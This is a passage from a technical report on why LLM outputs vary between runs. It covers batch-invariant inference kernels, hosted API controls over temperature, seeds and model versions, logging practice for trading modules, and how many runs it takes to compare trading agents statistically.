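Some routing methods let other requests affect the answer more directly. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an older method that assigns all the tokens in a batch to experts in sequence. If each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens, one customer's tokens can take places that another's would have filled. According to Xin and colleagues, some 8-bit number formats have a similar weakness because the software calculates a scaling factor from the whole batch.

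### Close calls between buying and holding

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the noise in token probabilities, which can shift without changing the text. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, each on a single GPU. They batched each test question with 1 to 15 randomly chosen others, ran it 50 times, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the texts diverged.

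Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 (0.1 to 0.9 according to the abstract) shifted most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. About 90 percent of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percent over the 50 runs, and about 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. The 90 percent figure is weak evidence of stability, because roughly 90 percent of the recorded probabilities were below 0.1, and many of those tokens had almost no chance of being chosen.

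The noise in the logits was about the same size at every probability. The difference comes from the softmax function. If a token has probability p and its logit shifts by a small amount Δz, the probability changes by approximately

$$\Delta p \approx p\,(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

A shift of 0.125, as in the "know" and "have" example, changes a probability of 50 percent by about 3.1 percentage points and a probability of 99 percent by about 0.1 percentage points.

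The next table applies the same shift to a choice between BUY and HOLD, ignoring SELL. The first row uses the gap of 0.1 from the XYZ example in the first section.

| BUY's lead over HOLD (logits) | Probability of BUY | After a shift of 0.125 against BUY | Action at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 49.4% | Changes to HOLD |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.6% | Stays BUY |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | Stays BUY |

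At temperature 0, numerical noise changes the chosen token only when it exceeds the top token's lead over the second. The middle row shows that a large shift in probability does not necessarily change the action.

Fu and colleagues expect the noise to have a substantial effect at temperatures above 0 too. That seems doubtful for a single choice between buying and holding. In the first row, two runs at temperature 1 would disagree about half the time with or without the shift, so the random draw matters far more than the noise.

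They also suggest estimating a model's exposure to this variation from the token probabilities of one run, which would take much less compute than repeating it. For a trading module, this would mean checking how much more probable the chosen action is than the next most likely one. The check suits a model that answers immediately, but a reasoning model may give its final BUY a probability of 99 percent even if an earlier near-tie between two words in its reasoning could have led to a different action.

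It is not clear which level of load makes answers most stable. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. The two studies used different ranges of batch size, and only Yuan and colleagues used several GPUs. Fu and colleagues found almost the same amount of noise on all four types of processor they tested, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei.

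### The repair and its cost

Batch-invariant kernels always add in the same order. In the four-number example, such a kernel would compute (a + b) + (c + d) whether the batch had one row or four. This makes them slower because no single order is fastest for every batch size. Splitting rows adds an unnecessary step when there are four, and keeping a row whole leaves half the processor idle when there is only one.

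Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, needs a further rule for dividing up those earlier tokens. Kernels often split them into equal parts, and the number of parts depends on the workload, so 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens become three parts of 256 and one of 232 under any load.

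The company measured the slowdown by having one GPU write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, which is 62 percent longer than standard vLLM. Later that month LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, added a deterministic mode based on the same kernels. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34 percent with LMSYS's two fastest attention kernels, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At the time, the mode did not support mixtures of experts or more than two GPUs per model.

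Support has grown since then. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documentation now includes a mixture-of-experts example, and its deterministic mode also works above temperature 0 if the request includes a seed. vLLM's equivalent mode runs on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, according to its *Batch Invariance* page. Both modes are off by default. An earlier version of vLLM's *Reproducibility* page described repeatable results as almost impossible on a live server, while the current version lists batch invariance as the only way to get them there.

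Deterministic modes slow down larger models and busier servers much more than the 2025 tests suggested. Xin and colleagues measured these modes in SGLang and vLLM on models of 30 and 70 billion parameters, each spread over four GPUs. Output tokens took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal, and the slowdown was worst on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs repeatable output on a shared server forces its entire batch onto the slower kernels, which cut total throughput by 56 percent in one test. A provider that offered repeatable output to one customer would slow down the others in the same batch.

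Researchers have since found cheaper methods, most of which keep the fast kernels and control what reaches them:

- *Detent* relies on the fact that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The problem is that the software chooses among them according to the batch, so the method fixes the few values that determine the choice.
- *CoRun* processes each prompt alone, then fills the batch with dummy entries so that it always has the same size while the model writes its answers.
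- *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch.
- LLM-42 writes with the fast kernels, recalculates the tokens in a fixed order and discards any that differ.

The table gives the overhead of several methods compared with standard serving. The tests used different models and workloads, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Method | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | 30 and 70 billion parameters, four GPUs | 1.67–10.3 times the time per token |
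| Detent | Same | 1.04–1.17 times the time per token |
| CoRun | One generation step for 32 requests | 32.6 ms instead of 19.4 ms (88.4 ms with batch-invariant kernels) |
| BlockLock | Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters | 5.4–6.9% more time |
| Tree-shaped addition across GPUs | Qwen3-8B, four GPUs | 22–63% more time |

A deterministic mode may not be exact for every model. Qin and colleagues compared logits bit by bit and found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every test on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma3-4B, it matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons across batch sizes with one attention kernel and 242 with another. SGLang's deterministic mode also had mismatches on Gemma, but Xin and colleagues found both modes exact on two larger models. A firm that depends on such a mode needs to test it with its own model and settings. Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, matched in all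 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they formally proved that its scheduling and caching cannot change the logits.

### Conditions for an exact repeat

Bitwise repeatability means that two runs produce identical numbers down to the last bit. Even with batch-invariant serving, it requires all of the following to stay the same:

- the model's weights and number format
- the complete prompt and the sampling settings, including the seed if the temperature is above 0
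- the type of GPU and the number of GPUs that share each layer
- the serving software, its version and the settings that determine which kernels it uses

Zhao and colleagues attach similar conditions to CoRun's guarantee, and vLLM guarantees repeatable results only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version. The tree-shaped method relaxes the condition on the number of GPUs but is among the slower options.

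Above temperature 0, the software must also tie the random numbers to each request rather than to its position in the batch. Otherwise, a request that moves to another position will get different random numbers. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode did not always do this. Seeded answers repeated exactly when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling, but they changed in all 20 tests in which one other request used greedy decoding or top-p.

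These conditions are easiest to meet over short periods on a firm's own machines. The locally run trading system in the second section gave identical replies in more than 99.8 percent of calls made weeks apart. To reproduce a decision exactly after a year, a firm would also need to keep the old software version and a GPU of the same type.

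## What control do hosted APIs offer over randomness?

Hosted APIs give customers little control over randomness, and on the newest models they give less than in 2023. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all described their seed settings as "best effort", so the same seed often gives the same answer but may not. Anthropic's recent models reject any change to temperature, and some of Google's ignore it. None of the four companies guarantees identical answers to identical requests.

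The table shows the controls over randomness that hosted APIs offer as of late 2026. A backend identifier is a code that the API returns with an answer to show which version of the serving system produced it. The OpenAI entries on GPT-5.2 and on the status of the seed come from users on the company's forum.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | Fixed on GPT-6 Astra; adjustable on GPT-5.2 only with reasoning off | Adjustable on GPT-4o | Error for any non-default value on Opus 4.7 and later | Ignored by Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite; an error in future generations |
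| Seed | Best effort; reportedly deprecated | Best effort, still a preview feature | None listed | Best effort |
| Backend identifier | `system_fingerprint`, introduced with the seed | `system_fingerprint` | None listed | None listed |
| Model names | Dated snapshots for many models; `chat-latest` moves | Deployment name chosen by the customer | Fixed names, no date on recent models | "Latest" names move; some version names redirect to newer models |
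| Identical answers | "Mostly", if seed, settings and fingerprint match | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed, even at temperature 0 | Not guaranteed |

### OpenAI

OpenAI introduced its seed setting in November 2023 for two models, one from the GPT-4 family and one from GPT-3.5. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), a customer should send the same seed, prompt and settings every time and check the `system_fingerprint` in each response. The fingerprint identifies the model weights, infrastructure and other configuration that produced the answer. It changes when the customer alters a setting or when OpenAI updates its serving system, which it expected to do a few times a year. If the seed, prompt, settings and fingerprint all match, the answers should mostly be identical.

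In an OpenAI demonstration, fixing the seed and setting the temperature to 0 did not make the outputs identical. The company first asked GPT-3.5 five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, without a seed and at temperature 0.7, and got five different stories. It then repeated the request five times with seed 123 and temperature 0. All five responses had the same fingerprint, but they contained four different texts. One was a separate story, and the other four matched until the last sentence, which ended in three different ways.

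OpenAI credited the seed with making the answers more consistent, but the second test also lowered the temperature. Greedy decoding makes no random draws for a seed to fix, so the lower temperature probably explains most of the improvement. A changed fingerprint can indicate a new backend, but a matching one does not rule out numerical differences that arise when a server batches requests differently.

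OpenAI seems to be phasing out the seed. Its *Deprecations* page gives shutdown dates of 28 September and 23 October 2026 for the two models that first supported it. A developer reports in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in Chat Completions, its older interface, and that the newer Responses interface doesn't have one. A forum post is weak evidence of company policy, but if this one is right, many trading agents have already lost the seed, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 can call tools, for example to fetch prices, only through Responses.

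OpenAI's reasoning models also restrict temperature. They generally accept no sampling settings, according to a table that users compiled in another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p only when its reasoning effort is "none", which is the default. In the bitcoin test described earlier, GPT-5.2 behaved almost identically at temperatures 0 and 0.7. If the users' table is correct, the API could have applied those temperatures only if the model ran without reasoning.

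GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has no "none" level for reasoning effort and accepts no custom temperature or top-p, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. It does not return token probabilities, so a customer cannot check whether BUY was only slightly more likely than HOLD.

In October, OpenAI added a Decisions interface, which uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into typed answers ten times faster than the Responses interface. It would suit a module that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The release notes give figures for its speed and capacity but none for repeatability.

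### Microsoft Azure

Microsoft's Azure cloud service offers OpenAI's models with the same seed and fingerprint. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* still labels the feature a preview, although the feature dates from a December 2023 API version.

Microsoft's demonstration is a better test of the seed than OpenAI's because Microsoft kept the temperature at 0.7 throughout. GPT-4o wrote the opening of a story about the origin of the universe, up to 50 tokens long, three times without a seed and three times with seed 42. The three unseeded openings all differed. With the seed, the first two were identical, and the third matched them for two sentences before it diverged. Three requests are a very small sample, but three unseeded answers would be unlikely to agree for that long at this temperature.

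The company warns that variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer answers are generally less repeatable. Trading modules that return only an action should therefore be more repeatable, though any text a reasoning model writes before the action also adds to the length.

### Anthropic

Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was the first Opus model to reject non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the API returns an error for these values on Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5. Customers of Claude Fable 5.2 must also leave these settings out, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

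Anthropic tells customers who had relied on temperature 0 that it "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models either. The *Method* page in Anthropic's Ruby library reference contains a similar warning.

Anthropic recommends steering its models with prompts instead, and offers an effort setting with five levels from "low" to "max". The same level can mean a different amount of reasoning on different models, because Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. The default is high on Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 but medium on Opus 5.5, so a customer who omits the setting and changes only the model name can also change how much the model reasons.

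Customers also cannot always turn reasoning off. It was off by default on Opus 4.8 and on by default on Opus 5. On Opus 5.5 it is always on, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

Anthropic's current models also no longer let developers control the form of an answer by writing the first words of the reply, such as the opening of a JSON object, or by forcing the model to call a particular tool. Structured outputs, which restrict the reply to a format the developer specifies, serve much the same purpose. They can ensure that the reply contains BUY, HOLD or SELL, but not that the model chooses the same one each time. On Fable 5.2, organizations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use structured outputs, so their software has to check the format itself.

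### Google

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes answers at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic" and says the model makes a best effort to repeat its answer when the seed is fixed. In one developer's report, *The Gemini API is exibiting non-deterministic behavior for the `gemini-2.5-pro` model*, two identical requests with seed 42 and temperature 0.1 gave different results. Asked to list the racing numbers legible in a photograph, the model returned an empty list the first time and "11" the second. This is a single case, but it shows that even a very short structured answer can change.

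Google's advice on temperature has become stricter with each generation of models. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, from November 2025, strongly recommended the default temperature of 1.0. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that lower values may make the model repeat itself or degrade its performance. Google later advised developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from requests to all Gemini 3 models.

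In July 2026, Google deprecated the three settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them, and future generations will return an error. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* confirms that the company's cloud service ignores them too. Ignoring the settings is worse for a customer than returning an error, as Anthropic does, because a module can keep requesting temperature 0 for months without any sign that it has no effect. The seed is not among the deprecated settings.

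Google suggests giving the model explicit rules in its standing instructions to make its output more deterministic. Such rules can make one action clearly more likely than the others, but the software still draws the answer at random.

### What a fixed temperature means for a trade

Gemini 3 and Claude both have a default temperature of 1.0, according to their documentation. The next table shows how often two runs would choose different actions at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.2, assuming that BUY and HOLD are the only options and that the logits are the same in both runs. At temperature 0, the two runs would always choose the same action.

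| BUY's lead over HOLD (logits) | Runs that disagree at temperature 0.2 | Runs that disagree at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 39% |
| 3 | less than 0.001% | 9% |
| 5 | less than 0.001% | 1.3% |

Only the lead divided by the temperature matters, so a lead of 5 at temperature 1 gives the same result as a lead of 1 at temperature 0.2. In either case, two runs would have only about a 3 percent chance of matching on all 252 trading days of a year. A 50 percent chance would require a lead of about 6.6 every day at temperature 1, which is unrealistic when the market gives no clear signal.

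The calculation leaves out the variation that a reasoning model's intermediate text adds. Customers also lose top-p and top-k, which could have excluded an unlikely SELL.

### Moving names and retired models

To repeat a decision, a customer needs the same model, but some model names are designed to point to different models over time. OpenAI updated the model behind `chat-latest` four times between late June and late November 2026, and recommends other models for production use. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to a new model in January and again in May.

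Providers can also redirect a model name that includes a version number to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October it has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

On the same day, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A trading module that requested Gemini 3.5 Flash at temperature 0 therefore got a different model, which ignored the temperature setting without returning an error. The preview name for Gemini 3 Pro has pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro since March, so a researcher who reruns the bitcoin test under the old name would get results from a newer model.

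OpenAI offers dated snapshots of many models, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Anthropic describes undated names such as `claude-opus-5` as fixed. The system around a model can still change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an error in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, processed images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. A module that reads price charts as images could have traded differently after the fix, under the same model name.

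Providers eventually retire their hosted models. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialized variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, though safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. After that, researchers will not be able to rerun the original GPT-5 model from Alpha Arena's first contest through OpenAI's standard API.

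GPT-5-mini shuts down on the same day, less than three months after the *EvolveTrade* study of it appeared. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a retired model.

Access can also depend on past use. Since September 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. A team that had never used Gemini 2.5 Flash could therefore no longer repeat Collodel's test of how wording affects interest-rate forecasts.

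Anthropic restricts who can replay stored conversations in full. Its models return their reasoning in thinking blocks, which a customer's software sends back in later calls. Blocks from Fable 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or a linked account. If an outside auditor used an unlinked account to replay a trading conversation, the request would succeed, but the API would drop the blocks and the model would respond without the earlier reasoning.

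### Settings lost on the way

Many customers reach a model through other software, which can change the settings without telling them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, while Anthropic's own API rejects requests that set them. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its own general setting for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and later models. If a customer leaves out a setting, OpenRouter may fill in a default, such as a temperature of 1.0, according to its *Parameters* page.

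A small programming error can have the same effect. Agno, a framework for building agents, used a check like this one before sending a request:

```
if temperature:
    request["temperature"] = temperature
```

Python treats the number 0 as false, so Agno's software left an explicit temperature of 0 out of its API requests. According to Agno's *Honor temperature 0 on Claude for deterministic output*, the API then used its default of nearly 1.0. Customers who had asked for the least randomness got close to the most that Anthropic allows. Agno corrected the check so that only a missing value counts as unset. With Opus 4.7 and later models, the corrected software should produce an error, because those models reject a temperature of 0.

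Errors of that kind are inconvenient but easy to notice. The coding tool Cursor kept sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 on Amazon's cloud after the model had stopped accepting one, and the requests failed. A user reported the problem in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, and the company confirmed the mistake.

A customer can test whether a temperature setting works by asking for something open-ended, such as a random word, twenty times at temperature 0 and twenty times at temperature 1. If the answers vary as much at 0 as at 1, the setting probably isn't reaching the model.

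### What customers cannot choose

A customer using a hosted API controls only the prompt, the model name and a shrinking set of sampling options. The provider decides which machines handle the request, which other requests share the batch and which kernels do the arithmetic, and it does not report these choices with the answer. The closest thing to a report was the fingerprint, which combined the whole configuration into one code.

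Customers make some choices that may affect the hardware or the serving system. OpenAI sells several speeds of service. It announced its Ultrafast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol as up to 14 times faster than standard processing, which suggests that the two run on different machines or with different software. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 through six platforms, which are run by Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A firm that switches platforms or speeds may change the numerical results without changing the model. Keeping both constant removes one possible cause of variation, but the provider can still move requests between machines.

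A firm can avoid these limits by running an open model locally, as in the repeatable trading system described earlier, and keeping the hardware and software unchanged.

### The providers' reasons

Providers have an economic reason to keep control of batching, because guaranteeing repeatable output slows their servers down. OpenAI values flexibility enough to charge 30 percent less than its standard rate if a customer gives it up to two hours to finish a request, and 40 percent less for up to eight hours. Guaranteeing exact repeats would take away some of that flexibility.

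The providers also argue that sampling settings are the wrong controls for reasoning models. Google trains and tunes Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature, and the looping it warns about is a serious problem for a model that must write thousands of tokens before it answers. Anthropic presents its effort setting as the control for depth of reasoning, response time and cost.

These are good reasons to keep the default temperature when quality matters most, but they do not show that answers repeat more often at the default. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons, not how the software draws each token. More reasoning could help a model settle on the same trade each time, or it could give two runs more chances to diverge.

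Removing temperature took away a setting that can reduce variation, as it did for DeepSeek in the bitcoin test. Temperature 0 never guaranteed exact repeats, so customers did not lose those.

### What a customer can record

Since a customer cannot count on repeating a decision, the record made at the time is often the only evidence of how it came about. The API response supplies much of that record. Microsoft's sample response contains an ID, the time, the model's name, the fingerprint and the number of tokens. The name is only "gpt-4", which does not identify a snapshot, so the customer also has to record which version it deployed.

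For the XYZ example in the first section, a log entry might look like this:

```
{"sent": "2026-10-14T12:55:02Z",
 "model_requested": "gemini-3.7-flash",
 "model_reported": "gemini-3.8-flash",
 "settings_sent": {"thinking_level": "medium"},
 "prompt": "You manage a stock portfolio. ...",
 "reply": {"action": "BUY", "shares": 20, "reason": "..."},
 "software": "trading-module 1.4"}
```

If the API reports the model that answered, comparing its name with the requested one reveals Google's redirection. Customers should record the settings their software sent, because a configuration file would have shown temperature 0 throughout the period of Agno's error. They should also record the platform, the speed of service, any seed or fingerprint, and the name and version of any intermediary.

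The same log should show whether a model other than the one requested answered. Anthropic's models can decline a request on safety grounds, and customers can choose to have a different Claude model answer it automatically.

The model's reasoning is harder to record. Since Opus 4.7, Anthropic has returned thinking blocks without readable text unless the customer asks for a summary. A summary may help a reviewer understand a trade, but it leaves out some of the reasoning that led to the trade.

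Prompts are safest in the customer's own systems. OpenAI let developers store reusable prompts on its platform, but it scheduled that feature to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move their prompts into their own code.

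## How many runs does it take to judge a trading agent?

Judging a trading agent can take hundreds of runs, but researchers usually make between one and five. Suppose an agent's yearly return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. To detect a true difference of 2 points between two such agents, a researcher needs about 318 runs of each. Those runs would still cover only one price history, so they would show how much the model's answers vary but not how the agents would do in a different market.

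### One backtest is one draw

An LLM agent, unlike a conventional trading program, can earn different returns each time it runs on the same prices, so a single backtest shows only one of its possible returns.

If two identical agents have returns with a standard deviation of 9 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 9 × √2, or 12.7 points. One agent will beat the other by more than 5 points in about 69 percent of comparisons, and by more than 10 points in 43 percent. If the agents had different prompts that made no real difference, one prompt would usually look clearly better.

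Repeating an experiment can reverse its conclusion. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), LLM agents place orders at successive stages of a simulated supply chain, and a score called bullwhip measures how much each stage amplifies swings in demand. The study tested the effect of a fire on the chain with three games per condition, then repeated the games of two models, DeepSeek and Luna, with identical prompts, seeds and settings. For Luna, the factory's bullwhip in the first round was similar without the fire (63.6) and with it (59.5), but in the second round it was 17.1 without the fire and 99.4 with it. Failed calls had disturbed some of the first round's games without the fire. The games with the fire had no failures, yet one supplier's score still rose from 8.0 to 134.2 between rounds. A trading account also carries early differences forward, so the same thing can happen in a backtest.

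### The sample size

The number of runs needed for each agent is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of returns between runs, and δ is the true difference the researcher wants to detect. The two z values come from the normal distribution. The first, 1.96, limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal agents to 5 percent (the significance level). The second, 0.84, gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size δ (the power). With σ = 9 and δ = 2:

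$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2 \times 81}{4} \approx 318$$

The next table repeats the calculation for other values. The 56-stock benchmark described earlier had a standard deviation of about 4.6 points between runs, and the bitcoin test's ranges correspond to standard deviations of roughly 11 to 21 points.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
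|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 points | 84 runs of each agent | 14 | 4 |
| 9 points | 318 | 51 | 13 |
| 15 points | 883 | 142 | 36 |

The smallest entries are slightly too low because the formula assumes the researcher knows σ. An entry of 4 should be 5 or 6.

Running two agents 318 times each over a year of daily trading takes about 160,000 model calls. At *MemTrial*'s cost of $14.50 a run with GPT-4.1 mini, the total would be about $9,200, and a large reasoning model would cost far more. With three runs of each agent and σ = 9, the difference between the agents must be about 21 points or more for a researcher to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

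Three runs also give a poor estimate of σ. If their standard deviation is 9 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true value runs from about 5 to 57. With the same standard deviation from 20 runs, the interval narrows to about 7 to 13, so a pilot of about 20 runs is a sensible way to plan the full experiment.

A few runs can be enough when an agent holds many small positions. In the *EvolveTrade* study, the agent that rewrote its own instructions beat the fixed-prompt agent by 1.8 points in January 2025, averaged over three runs each. That gap is about four times its standard error, which for that month supports Kim and colleagues' argument that the gains do not come from a single lucky run. In April 2025, however, the same agent trailed by 1.9 points, which more runs of January would not have revealed.

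### More runs or more market history

Reruns on one price history do not measure market risk (see the second section). *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in a review of 18 studies. Even an agent that makes exactly the same trades in every run may have profited only because the market happened to suit it.

The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years tested. An agent with a true ratio of 1 therefore needs about four years of returns before the result differs significantly from zero at the 5 percent level, and an agent with a ratio of 0.5 needs about fifteen. Zhang's *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers, found a median test length of 12 months.

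If a researcher runs two agents R times on each of M separate market periods, the variance of the estimated difference between them is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{period}}}{M} + \frac{2\,\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{M R}$$

where σ_period measures how much the true gap between the agents changes from one period to another. The table uses σ_period = 6 and σ_run = 9.

| Market periods | Runs of each agent per period | Standard error of the difference |
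|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1 points |
| 1 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.3 |

On a single period, the error never falls below 6 points, however many runs the researcher adds. Running the agent once on each of ten periods gives a better answer than running it ten times on one period, at the same cost.

Separate periods are scarce because the model may have memorized past markets from its training data. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) avoids this problem by using simulated prices. Twelve trading policies, some of them LLMs, were tested on the same ten price paths in each setting, so no policy benefited from an easier market. The researchers averaged each model's repeated answers within a path before comparing policies.

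The word "seed" can refer to either source of variation. In that benchmark a seed selects the price path, while in many trading papers it labels a rerun on the same prices. *QuantCortex* (2026), an audit of financial machine-learning backtests, measures the two separately. It reports the spread over five model seeds on one history, and it resamples the dates of that history to estimate the uncertainty due to the history itself.

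### Measures of agreement

A one-year backtest gives only one return but about 250 daily decisions, so researchers need far fewer runs to measure how well runs agree than to compare profits. The second section used two measures of agreement: the agreement rate between pairs of runs, and the modal share, which is the share of runs that give the most common action. Researchers also use unanimity, the share of decision steps on which all k runs choose the same action. For numerical answers, such as a target percentage, they can use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between situations rather than from differences between runs.

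The measures can give very different figures for the same data. When four of five runs return BUY and one returns HOLD, the modal share is 80 percent, the agreement rate is 60 percent, and unanimity for that day is zero.

Unanimity also depends on the number of runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* gives the example of a model that returns its usual answer with probability 0.9 and one other answer with probability 0.1. The chance that k independent runs all agree is

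$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

| Runs | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

The model is equally stable in every row. The expected modal share also depends on the number of runs, though less strongly. For a model that chooses between two actions with equal probability, it is 75 percent over three runs and 64 percent over eight. The average agreement rate between pairs of runs does not depend on the number of runs, so it is the easiest measure to compare between studies.

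None of these three percentages allows for agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa and its relative for many runs, Fleiss' kappa, do so:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed agreement between pairs of runs, and P_e is the agreement expected if each run picked its actions at random in the same proportions. In the bitcoin test, two GPT-5.2 runs seem to have agreed on about 80 percent of days. Random picks in the proportions assumed in the second section would agree on 66 percent, so kappa is about 0.41, below the 0.8 that researchers often treat as the threshold for strong agreement.

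Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often repeated runs of the same agent agreed, using models from late 2026. Each agent received simulated monthly returns and eight candidate predictors, and decided whether it could forecast returns better than their historical average. Liu ran each agent three times on each of 40 samples. All three verdicts matched in 70 to 85 percent of samples, depending on the model and on whether the data contained a real signal. Run-to-run variation accounted for 26 percent of the variance of a single verdict for Claude Opus 5.5, 41 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 46 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra (intraclass correlations of 0.74, 0.59 and 0.54).

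Opus was the most consistent of the three, but in 34 percent of 110 samples that contained no signal, it wrongly claimed that it could beat the average.

### Same decision, different tool calls

*Replayable Financial Agents* applies unanimity to agents that call tools before they decide. Raffi Khatchadourian of IBM calls the method DFAH, short for Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness. The current version of the paper analyses 2,957 recorded runs on two tasks with 50 invented cases each. In one, the agent checks a suspicious transaction and answers "escalate", "dismiss" or "investigate". In the other, it deals with an error in financial data and answers "auto-fix", "escalate" or "quarantine".

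The table shows the percentage of cases in which every run gave the same decision and the percentage in which every run called the same tools in the same order. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Runs per case | Transactions: decision | Transactions: tool sequence | Data errors: decision | Data errors: tool sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
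| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% | 41% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the widest gap. On data errors, its decisions were unanimous in 84 percent of cases, but its tool sequences matched in only 26 percent. Some of these differences are harmless, such as two lookups in reverse order, but others change what the agent does. In one case with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that refers the problem to a human.

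The study has several weaknesses as a comparison of models:

- The runs per case differ. GPT-OSS's 86 percent over eight runs is a stricter result than Sonnet's 82 percent over three. If all cases were equally unstable, GPT-OSS would score about 95 percent over three runs, and Sonnet about 59 percent over eight.
- When the software could not find a valid decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default: "investigate" for transactions and "quarantine" for data errors. Repeated failures to read an answer therefore count as agreement, and the records do not show which decisions were defaults. Even the three matching "quarantine" decisions above could include some.
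- The software left temperature out of its requests to Anthropic, although its logs recorded zero. The Claude models therefore ran at their default setting, while the others received a request for temperature 0.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only 44 transaction cases, and Claude Opus 4 only 25 data errors.

The second section took results from a survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, which drew on an earlier version of Khatchadourian's study. The current version also replaces those results. It drops the correlation across all models and one of the three tasks, a portfolio exercise with inconsistent totals and labels. The study therefore no longer supports the earlier finding that repeatability and accuracy were unrelated.

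*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a follow-up that tested newer models and recorded more detail, ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases in July 2026. The modal share for decisions was 95 percent for Terra and 94 percent for Sonnet 5. For complete tool paths, including the inputs and results of each call, it was 52 percent for Terra and 45 percent for Sonnet 5. The lowest possible share over three runs is 33 percent.

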